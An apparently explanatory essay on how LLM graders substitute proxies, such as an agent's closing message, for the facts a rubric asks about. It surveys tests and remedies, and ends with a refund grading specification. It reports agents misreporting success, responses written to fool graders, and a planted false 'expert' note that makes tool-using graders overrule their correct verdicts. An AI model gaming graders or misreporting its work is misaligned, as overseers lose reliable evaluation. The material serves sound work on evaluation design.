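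A grader can fail a reversal because of the order of the texts rather than a preference for some quality in them. In 94% of cases, Llama's choice depended on which biography came first. Uyar examined 50 failures from each model and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's mainly to order. A prompt that told the models more forcefully to follow the criterion raised Qwen's share of fully correct sets to 67.0% but lowered Llama's to 13.2%. With that prompt, Llama picked the first biography 99.4% of the time. When the rubric was an answer key, both models were right on all four versions at least 97% of the time.

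Bagaria and colleagues also reversed medical criteria while keeping the replies fixed. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for replies written by one model and 32.2% for replies written by another. They found that a classifier could predict the grader's verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

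A grader can pass a reversal test and still use a stand-in. Suppose the criterion changes from "the refund was issued" to "the refund was not issued". A grader that relies on the agent's closing message will change its verdict from "pass" to "fail", as the test requires, without looking at the billing record. A better test replaces the criterion with the suspected stand-in, "the agent says that it issued a refund". The two criteria have different answers whenever the agent claims a refund it did not issue, so a grader that gives the same verdict on both in such a case is probably judging the claim. The Tom W. experiment made the same comparison with people.

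### Withholding the evidence

A verdict that rests on a piece of evidence should not be given once that evidence is removed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested this on 300 claims by replacing the relevant evidence with human-written passages about other claims. The graders withheld a definite verdict on most claims, which is a fairly good result. One with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims (14%), and one with 27 billion did so on 21 (7%).

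Most of those definite verdicts, 33 of the 43 and 17 of the 21, matched the ones the same grader gave when it had the evidence. The graders may have learned the answers in training, and 27 and 17 of the verdicts, respectively, were correct. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that fact-checking models often keep their predictions after the supporting evidence is removed, and attributes this partly to what they learned in training.

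Removing the evidence can't by itself show whether a grader relied on memory or a stand-in. An experimenter can rule out memory by using facts that no model could have learned, such as newly generated billing records. If the grader still answers "pass" after such a record is removed, it must be using other evidence or guessing. If it abstains, the experimenter should also check that it gives a verdict when the record is present, since a grader that always answers "cannot assess" would pass this test too.

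### Comparing criterion scores with the overall verdict

Some graders score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how far the overall verdict follows from the criterion scores, which they call schematic adherence. For judgment i, let oᵢ be the overall score and fᵢⱼ the score on criterion j. They fit

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

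and a second version with squares and products of the scores. Adherence is the larger of the two R² values, where R² is the share of variation in the overall scores that the criterion scores explain.

They tested four graders on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot queries, with a rubric that covered correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The criterion scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 70.8% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without.

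Some of that gap may be legitimate. Graders using the rubric had to consider how much each criterion mattered for the topic, so correctness could properly count for more in a mathematics question than in a poem. An equation with one fixed set of weights can't capture that difference, so it would appear as unexplained variation. Low adherence therefore shows that something besides a fixed combination of the criteria affected the verdict, but it doesn't show that this influence was improper.

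High adherence is even weaker evidence of sound grading. If a grader forms one impression of an answer and scores every criterion to match, the criterion scores will predict the overall score perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, with correlations above 0.93 between the scores for most pairs of criteria. But good answers may be good in several ways at once, so the correlations alone don't prove that the grader relied on a single impression. For the refund rubric, schematic adherence can show whether the refund score affected the total, but not whether the grader based that score on the billing record or the closing message.

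The usual way of ranking models hides these problems. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players from wins and losses. After the conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini. That figure was high because the conversion had removed most of the detail that revealed the mismatch, not because the verdicts had become more faithful to the rubric.

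### Auditing the rubric before use

All the methods above need a grader to test, but a rubric's author can look for problems earlier by asking whether each criterion comes with a way to check whether it has been met. Aich and colleagues tested whether software can find such problems, using a list of nine rubric defects called RIFT (the Rubric Failure Taxonomy). They took 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks and created 720 versions with planted defects. To plant one defect, ungrounded verification, they deleted the information a criterion gave for checking a fact. One of their examples is the criterion "Totals are correct" with no list of the correct totals for the 30 invoices.

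The main test used 480 of these versions, in which one of eight defects affected half the criteria. A simple classifier correctly identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It used 17 numerical signals, such as how many members of a simulated expert panel considered a criterion essential. Claude Opus 4.8 instead read the task and the rubric and named the defect directly. It was right 56.7% of the time on the same versions plus the 60 originals. It identified none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the original rubrics as sound.

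The classifier had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled examples and saw how each signal had changed from the original rubric, whereas Opus 4.8 saw one rubric at a time and had an extra option, "none". Like Opus 4.8, a rubric's author normally has no clean original to compare with. The classifier also often confused ungrounded verification with subjective language. Still, Opus 4.8's score of zero is a reason not to ask a general-purpose model to "find the problems" in a rubric and then take its failure to mention missing evidence as approval.

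Most of the signals measure whether the criteria are essential, relevant and well balanced, not whether the grader can check them. "The refund was issued" is highly relevant to a refund task, so it would probably do well on these signals even if the grader will never see the billing record.

Roy and colleagues' framework, PReMISE, directly checks whether each criterion is response-observable, using a majority vote of three models. The models also check four other properties, such as whether the criterion covers only one behaviour. PReMISE then averages the number of properties passed into a score out of five. A criterion that fails only on observability still scores four, so an author worried about substitution should look at the separate answers. The models need a description of the evidence the real grader will have, or they can't tell whether it will include the billing record.

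PReMISE also measures how easily responses can earn a high score without deserving it. For each criterion, one model writes 500 responses that aim to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A grader scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see those scores, decides whether each high-scoring response really violates the intent. The Verified Fool Rate is

VFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[scoreᵢ ≥ 7] · Vᵢ,

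where N is the number of responses and Vᵢ is 1 if the third model confirms a violation and 0 otherwise. Rubrics from six existing or new methods had rates between 30% and 52%, before Roy and colleagues applied their repairs.

Graders were not consistently hardest to fool on the rubrics where they agreed most. The rubrics with the lowest rate, 30%, also had the lowest agreement, with an alpha of 0.32. Those with the highest rate had an alpha of 0.56, and another set had a rate of 33% and an alpha of 0.58.

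The rate can be too high or too low. Human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the third model reported, so some of the counted responses may have been acceptable. On the other hand, a more capable attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed. More importantly for proxy substitution, the third model can confirm a violation only if it has the evidence to detect it, so it would miss an invented refund claim just as the grader would.

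### Testing whether the score predicts the outcome

Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood marker, because measuring survival would take years. But a marker that predicts which patients live longer may not predict which treatments extend life. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this lesson to companies that use LLM graders to decide whether to release a product change.

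Schultzberg's test looks at past changes instead of individual verdicts. For each change, the company records how much the grader's score and the real outcome moved in an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others the old one. If the two move together across many comparable changes, the score has what he calls trial-level surrogacy. The agent that began ending every transcript confidently would be a clear counterexample, because its pass rate rose but its success rate didn't.

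Suppose a new change moves the grader's score by x, and let τ be its unknown effect on the outcome. The company releases the change without an A/B test only if

P(τ ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α,

where α is the risk it will accept. It drops the change if P(τ > 0 | x) ≤ α, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support agent, with α = 0.1 and a fairly strong relationship between score and outcome, the company would release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would still need an A/B test.

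His analysis also shows how a small difference in grading can reverse a conclusion. Say a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The grader recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, and wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from both. The pass rates are

old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.5855
new: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.5830.

A real improvement of 2 points therefore appears as a fall of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. A grader whose scores depend on wording is likely to have this problem whenever a change affects how the product's replies are worded.

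Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for measurement noise, the change in rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the change in clicks. Under the rule, a headline could be released without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 needed a test. The weak relationship is not surprising, because the ratings measured clarity rather than appeal, but the result shows that the rule can prevent reliance on a precise score that doesn't predict the outcome.

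The method needs many past experiments that resemble the next change. In simulations with 100 past changes and a target risk of 5%, the estimated rule exceeded that risk in 20% of cases. Combining different kinds of change can also create a relationship that doesn't exist within any of them. Once a company releases changes based on the score alone, it no longer sees their outcomes, so Schultzberg recommends still running A/B tests on a random sample of them.

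Trial-level surrogacy doesn't show why a grader gave a particular verdict. A grader that uses an undisclosed stand-in would pass if the stand-in had predicted the outcome across past changes. For refunds, checking the billing record is simpler and settles each case. Trial-level surrogacy is more useful for outcomes that no grader can look up at grading time, such as later effects on users.

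## What prevents substitution?

Developers can write the fact the grader needs into the criterion, let the grader look it up, or have code or a person check the criterion instead. When none of these works, they can let the grader abstain.

### Write the fact into the criterion

The easiest remedy is to put any fact the grader needs in the rubric. A grader that checks whether an answer "names a 2023 physics laureate" has to rely on its training data for the winners' names. The developer can instead write "names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics". The criterion is then response-observable, because the grader only has to find one of those names in the answer.

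*LLM as a Judge*, a guide from the testing-software company Promptfoo, contains both kinds of criterion. Its opening example requires a reply to give the correct steps for cancelling a subscription, but doesn't list them. A later example names the account settings, the cancellation button and the confirmation. The guide also suggests attaching a grading note to each test question. For a question about deleting every table in a database schema, the note allows an answer that deletes the whole schema, but only if it warns about losing data. Listing acceptable alternatives makes the grader less likely to reject a correct answer because it isn't in the reference.

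The tests with and without reference answers are strong evidence for supplying the answer. More detailed criteria don't necessarily help if they contain no new facts. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two answers to each question in JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with one it had written from the question alone.

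Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o saw sample answers before writing the criteria, and to 73.3% with Shen and colleagues' full method. That method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy. It then removes criteria that repeat others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Removing criteria that favour the weaker model could still leave a proxy in place. If the stronger model also writes more precisely, a criterion that rewards precise wording would remain.

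Someone has to find each fact and update it when it changes, and the method can't supply facts that differ from run to run.

A less obvious drawback is that criteria nobody can rewrite this way may disappear from the rubric. "The advice solved the user's problem" might become "the reply lists three steps", which is easy to check but doesn't measure the same thing. *AJ-Bench* removed desktop tasks with subjective elements and kept those whose completion produces a visible change. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels, but a shop that treated its service rubric the same way would stop measuring much of what its customers care about.

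Narrow criteria can also look better than they are. In Roy and colleagues' comparison, the rubrics that were hardest to fool came from a method whose criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset.

The developer can avoid losing a criterion by keeping its original wording, marking it as unassessed and reporting its weight. If unassessed criteria carry 30 of 100 points, the developer should report a perfect result on the rest as "70 of 70 assessed points, 30 points not assessed" rather than "100%".

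### Let the grader look the fact up

*AJ-Bench* tests whether graders do better when they can inspect what an agent left behind. Its 155 tasks and 516 trajectories cover web searches, files, databases and office documents. For the tasks with files, databases and documents, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so the grader could query the database or open the document before deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

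The benchmark reports F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are correct, and recall is the share of successful runs that the grader passes. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a grader needs both to be high to get a high score. Two models graded the same material with and without tools.

| Material | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
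|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Text documents | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Files and folders | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Databases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Deep web searches | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Broad web searches | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Tools raised each model's average by about 0.13, but neither model became reliable. On the database set, which is roughly balanced, GPT-5 mini with tools did about as well as a grader that passes every run. If half the runs succeed, such a grader has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. GPT-5 mini's result is discouraging for the refund case, since a billing record is a database entry.

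Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them, so a model that reads transcripts better can partly make up for the lack of tools. More reasoning did little to improve the scores of graders with tools. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72, 0.76 and 0.74 at low, medium and high effort, and DeepSeek did equally well with and without extended reasoning. Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of tool use did raise its scores on the sets where the researchers tried it.

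This remedy costs more than rewriting a criterion. Each office trajectory in the benchmark needed its own cloud machine. The researchers also left out searches for prices and other facts that change quickly, because a later check might give a different answer. A shop's records can also change before the grader checks them. If an employee issues the refund an hour after the agent fails to, a grader that looks the next day may credit the agent. The shop should therefore save the record when the run ends, or have the grader check who issued the refund and when.

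### Graders that find the evidence and overrule it

A grader with access to the evidence may still not follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four tool-using graders runs from five sets of tasks, three of them from *AJ-Bench*. They then repeated the grading with one added sentence, which falsely claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the grader's own. This reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

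In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note about the outcome, the grader counted the new rows, checked the required fields and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a note saying that the agent had failed, the grader made similar checks and again found all 200 rows, but it wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the run.

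A panel of three models compared the two versions of each reversed verdict. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the grader had reached the right conclusion and then overruled it. The two smaller open-weight graders more often stopped checking early or invented a reason. The Claude graders also changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they investigated for longer. This gives little reason to expect that telling a grader to investigate more thoroughly would help, although harder cases may also take longer.

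The proxy here is the expert's supposed opinion. In the database case, the grader wrote that it was deferring to that opinion, so a reader could have caught the error. In other cases, the grader did not mention the opinion's influence. One grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the run over placements it had called "debatable".

An agent's own claim of success might have a similar effect, but Brown and colleagues didn't test that. The note did about half as much damage when they placed it inside the transcript, where an agent's messages appear. Notes that asserted a fault moved the grader much more than notes that asked it to check for one, and "definitely" moved it more than "might". An agent's claim such as "Your refund has been processed" is equally firm, but it doesn't come from an expert.

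Four remedies were tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the grader, so it was right whenever the grader had been wrong. Each remedy could therefore also block useful corrections.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice distilled from the grader's past runs | 8% | 13% |
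| Cite evidence for each requirement or mark it unverified | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns a fail with no specific fault | 16% | 29% |

Suppose the grader is right in 80 of 100 cases before it sees a note. With no remedy, it would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 6, leaving 72 correct. With the warning, it would lose 4 and gain about 2, leaving 78. The warning seems worth adding, though it was written to resist a known kind of note and may work less well against others.

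Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts from the grader, because some verdicts lead the grader to a check it had missed. But only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. A developer can keep most of the benefit by withholding the earlier verdict until the grader has decided, then sending any disagreement to a person.

### Send each criterion to something that can settle it

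A single rubric often mixes criteria that need different kinds of evidence. A developer can route each criterion separately instead of giving them all to one grader.

| What settles the criterion | Who or what decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or an exact format | Code | The invoice lines add up to the stated total |
| A known answer | LLM grader with a reference answer | The treaty date is correct |
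| A public fact that may change | LLM grader with search | The cited standard is still in force |
| The state of a system | Code that queries it, or a tool-using grader | The shop issued the refund |
| The text itself | LLM grader | The explanation is clear |
| A fact that no available system holds | A person, or nobody yet | The advice solved the customer's problem |

Yu and colleagues built this choice into the rubrics they used to train a model on questions about images. Each criterion has a description, a weight, a reference and, where possible, a verifier tag such as "time", "list" or "text". About 61% of the criteria in their training data had a tag. For these, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and code compares it with the stored answer. The extracting model can't see the stored answer, so it can't copy from it. A language model judges the untagged criteria.

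One rule against substitution is that code must check a value from the response, not a judgment by the grading model. Without this rule, a rubric writer could ask the model whether the response describes a picture correctly, have code confirm that the model said "true", and call the result verified, even though the verdict was still the model's.

To test the routing, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses. The table shows how often three versions of the grader wrongly gave credit.

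| Type of response | Code check, answer hidden | No code check | Answer visible to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to exploit the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Routing helped, but most errors remained, probably because a language model still extracts the value and can report an answer that isn't in the response. Showing the grader the image made this worse. The grader then credited 14.1% of responses with no final answer, perhaps because it had worked out the answer itself. When a criterion concerns what a response contains, extra evidence about the right answer can mislead the grader.

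Code can also check a proxy instead of the outcome. One of Promptfoo's examples checks that the status field in a model's output reads "success". That works for checking the output, but it would be a poor way to check whether the task was done. In AppWorld, most of the status reports on failed runs read "success". Code that checks for a refund has to read the billing record rather than the agent's report.

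### Require evidence or an abstention

Some facts will still be missing when the grader runs. The rubric can therefore require the grader to cite the item in the evidence record that decides each verdict, and to answer "cannot assess" if there is no such item. The developer should list which sources count as evidence for each criterion, because the grader might otherwise cite the agent's closing message as evidence of a refund.

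The rule also has to distinguish a negative finding from a missing one. The verdict is "fail" if the billing record opens and contains no refund, but "cannot assess" if the billing system is down.

Brown and colleagues report the only direct test here of a rule that graders must cite evidence for each requirement or mark it unverified. The rule lowered harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. But those graders usually had the evidence and overruled it, so the test doesn't show what the rule does when evidence is missing, which is where it should help most.

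The result shows that a grader can cite evidence without following it. In the database case, the misled grader listed several facts showing that the agent had succeeded, added the expert's opinion and gave the opposite verdict. Where possible, code should determine the verdict from what the grader reports. For example, if the grader reports that the refund field is empty, code returns "fail". The grader could still misread the field, but it couldn't read it correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts it.

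### Count abstentions without rewarding them

Graders seldom abstain on their own, and a rule that makes them abstain more often also needs to specify how abstentions are scored. Suppose a grader passes 700 of 1,000 runs, fails 150 and abstains on 150. Excluding the abstentions gives a success rate of 700/850, or 82%, while counting them as failures gives 70%. Neither figure shows that the grader couldn't assess 15% of the runs.

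Let N be the number of runs, P the passes and U the abstentions. If all the definite verdicts are correct, the true success rate lies between

P/N and (P + U)/N,

which here means between 70% and 85%. The developer can report that range and then narrow it by having a person look up a random sample of the abstentions. If 20 of 50 turn out to be successes, about 60 of the 150 probably are, which gives an estimate of 76%.

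Whether to abstain at all depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the work meets the criterion, a the harm from a wrong pass, b the harm from a wrong fail and h the cost of having someone look up the fact. A pass then has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and a fail has an expected cost of pb. The grader should abstain when

h < min[(1 − p)a, pb].

In the invented set of transcripts, p was 0.894 after a confident closing. If a wrong fail does harm b = 1 and a wrong pass does ten times as much, the average harm is 1.06 for passing and 0.89 for failing. The shop should look up the record whenever the lookup costs less than 0.89 in the same units. The developer has to set this rule because the grader doesn't have p.

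A grader can also use abstention to avoid every difficult case, which makes its accuracy on the rest look excellent. Software can log whether the deciding item was available and count an abstention as an error if it was. The developer should also mix in runs with known outcomes and readable records, on which a sound grader would always give a verdict.

Agents shouldn't gain from abstentions either. If the shop leaves unassessed runs out of its results, an agent could raise its score by making its failures impossible to check. The shop should count the criterion as unmet if the agent caused the abstention, for example by leaving out the order number, and regrade the run later if the billing system was at fault.

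### Repair the wording

When the grader has the facts but still accepts bad work, rewording the criterion may help. Roy and colleagues' framework, PReMISE, collects cases that the grader misjudged using a criterion and has a language model propose edits to that criterion, limited to seven kinds.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Score code only if the user asked for code |
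| Name what earns no credit | Ignore headings and bullet points that add no meaning |
| Cap the score | Give at most 2 out of 5 if any claim is verifiably false |
| Split the criterion | Score helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately |
| Describe something observable | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions and derived steps |
| Warn about a known trick | Citing titles without discussing the papers is not expertise |
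| Stop strengths offsetting a core failure | A low score for correctness caps the total |

Roy and colleagues keep an edit to a criterion only if it makes the criterion harder to fool on separate test cases. In the stricter version, the edit also must not make graders less consistent on those cases. The Verified Fool Rate, which measures how often responses written to cheat a criterion earn a high score, fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they let agreement fall further, to 0.488, the fool rate dropped to 29.9%.

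The edits change wording but don't supply missing facts. The cap for false claims even requires an additional fact, since the grader has to know which claims are false. Wording that refers to observable features can also create a new proxy, because an answer may state its assumptions and list its steps but still reason badly. Roy and colleagues make a similar point about their own criteria. A cheating writer can use the rule that every claim must rest on evidence as a guide to what to imitate, such as citations and technical terms that lack real support.

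In the refund example, a developer could instruct the grader to "ignore confident claims of completion". That might stop the grader from passing the run based on the closing message, but the grader still couldn't determine whether the shop had paid.

### Record what the grader can't see

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose that developers document LLM graders on five cards with 45 questions. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the grader itself. Several questions are directly relevant to substitution: what the developer is trying to evaluate, whether anyone should evaluate it at all, how the developer validated the criteria and what the criteria miss. Developers would also provide the full prompt, including any reference material, and describe the harm that a wrong result could cause.

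Chehbouni and colleagues based the cards on research into summarisation, safety training and data labelling, but didn't test whether teams that fill them in build better graders. None of the 45 questions covers which fact settles each criterion, whether the grader has access to it, or how abstentions affect the score. A team could answer them all without noticing that its refund grader has no access to the billing record, although the question about what the criteria miss might prompt someone to check. Three more entries for each criterion would cover these points: the deciding fact, where the grader gets it, and what happens when it isn't available. Automated checks for ungrounded criteria, such as RIFT, cover only some of them.

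### A grading specification for the refund

Suppose a customer has returned an $80 kettle from order 4471 and the shop has confirmed that the order qualifies for a refund. The specification could look like this.

| Criterion | Evidence | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued the refund (essential) | Billing record for order 4471, saved when the run ends | Code | Pass if it shows an $80 refund by the agent with the status "processed". Fail if it opens and shows no such refund. Cannot assess if it won't open or the refund is pending |
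| The agent moved no other money (essential) | The customer's account history for the run | Code | Fail if it shows any other refund or charge by the agent. Cannot assess if it won't open |
| The agent reported the outcome truthfully (essential) | Closing message and billing record | A language model copies the claimed result and amount without seeing the record, then code compares them | Fail if they differ or the message reports no outcome. Cannot assess if the record won't open |
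| The explanation was clear and polite | The agent's messages | LLM grader | Quote the sentence that decided the score |
| The refund solved the customer's problem | A later survey of some customers | A person | Cannot assess at grading time. Report separately |

The run fails if any essential criterion fails. If none fails but at least one is unassessed, the overall verdict is "cannot assess". Otherwise the run passes. The score for clarity appears separately, so a polite message can't make up for a missing refund. Yu and colleagues use a similar rule in training, where failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero.

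Each verdict also includes the item it is based on, for example "fail: billing record 4471, refunds, none, read at 14:05". Software rejects any verdict whose item isn't in the saved record. The LLM grader that scores clarity is not given the billing result or any earlier review.

Assuming the agent moved no other money, the specification gives these results on the four matched runs from the refund test and on a fifth run in which the billing system is down.

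| Billing record | Closing message | Refund issued | Truthful report | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Claims a refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No refund | Claims a refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund | Admits failure | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No refund | Admits failure | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Unavailable | Claims a refund | Cannot assess | Cannot assess | Cannot assess |

The closing message now affects only the verdict on the agent's honesty, where it is the right thing to examine, and no longer affects the verdict on the refund.

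The shop should test the specification before relying on it. Promptfoo advises developers to label 30 to 50 examples, refine the rubric until the grader agrees with more than 90% of the labels, and then check it on examples they have set aside. For refunds, the labels should come from the billing system rather than from people reading transcripts. The examples should also include many false successes, because otherwise a grader that reads only the closing message could exceed 90% agreement.

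Suppose the shop then grades 1,000 runs and the code can read 980 of the records, which show 784 successes and 196 failures. The shop would report a success rate between 78.4% and 80.4%, with 20 runs unassessed.

Even here, "processed" in the billing record is a stand-in for the customer receiving the money, because a bank can still reject the payment. The specification should therefore state that "issued" means "marked as processed in the billing record", and the shop should compare a sample of those records with its bank statements.
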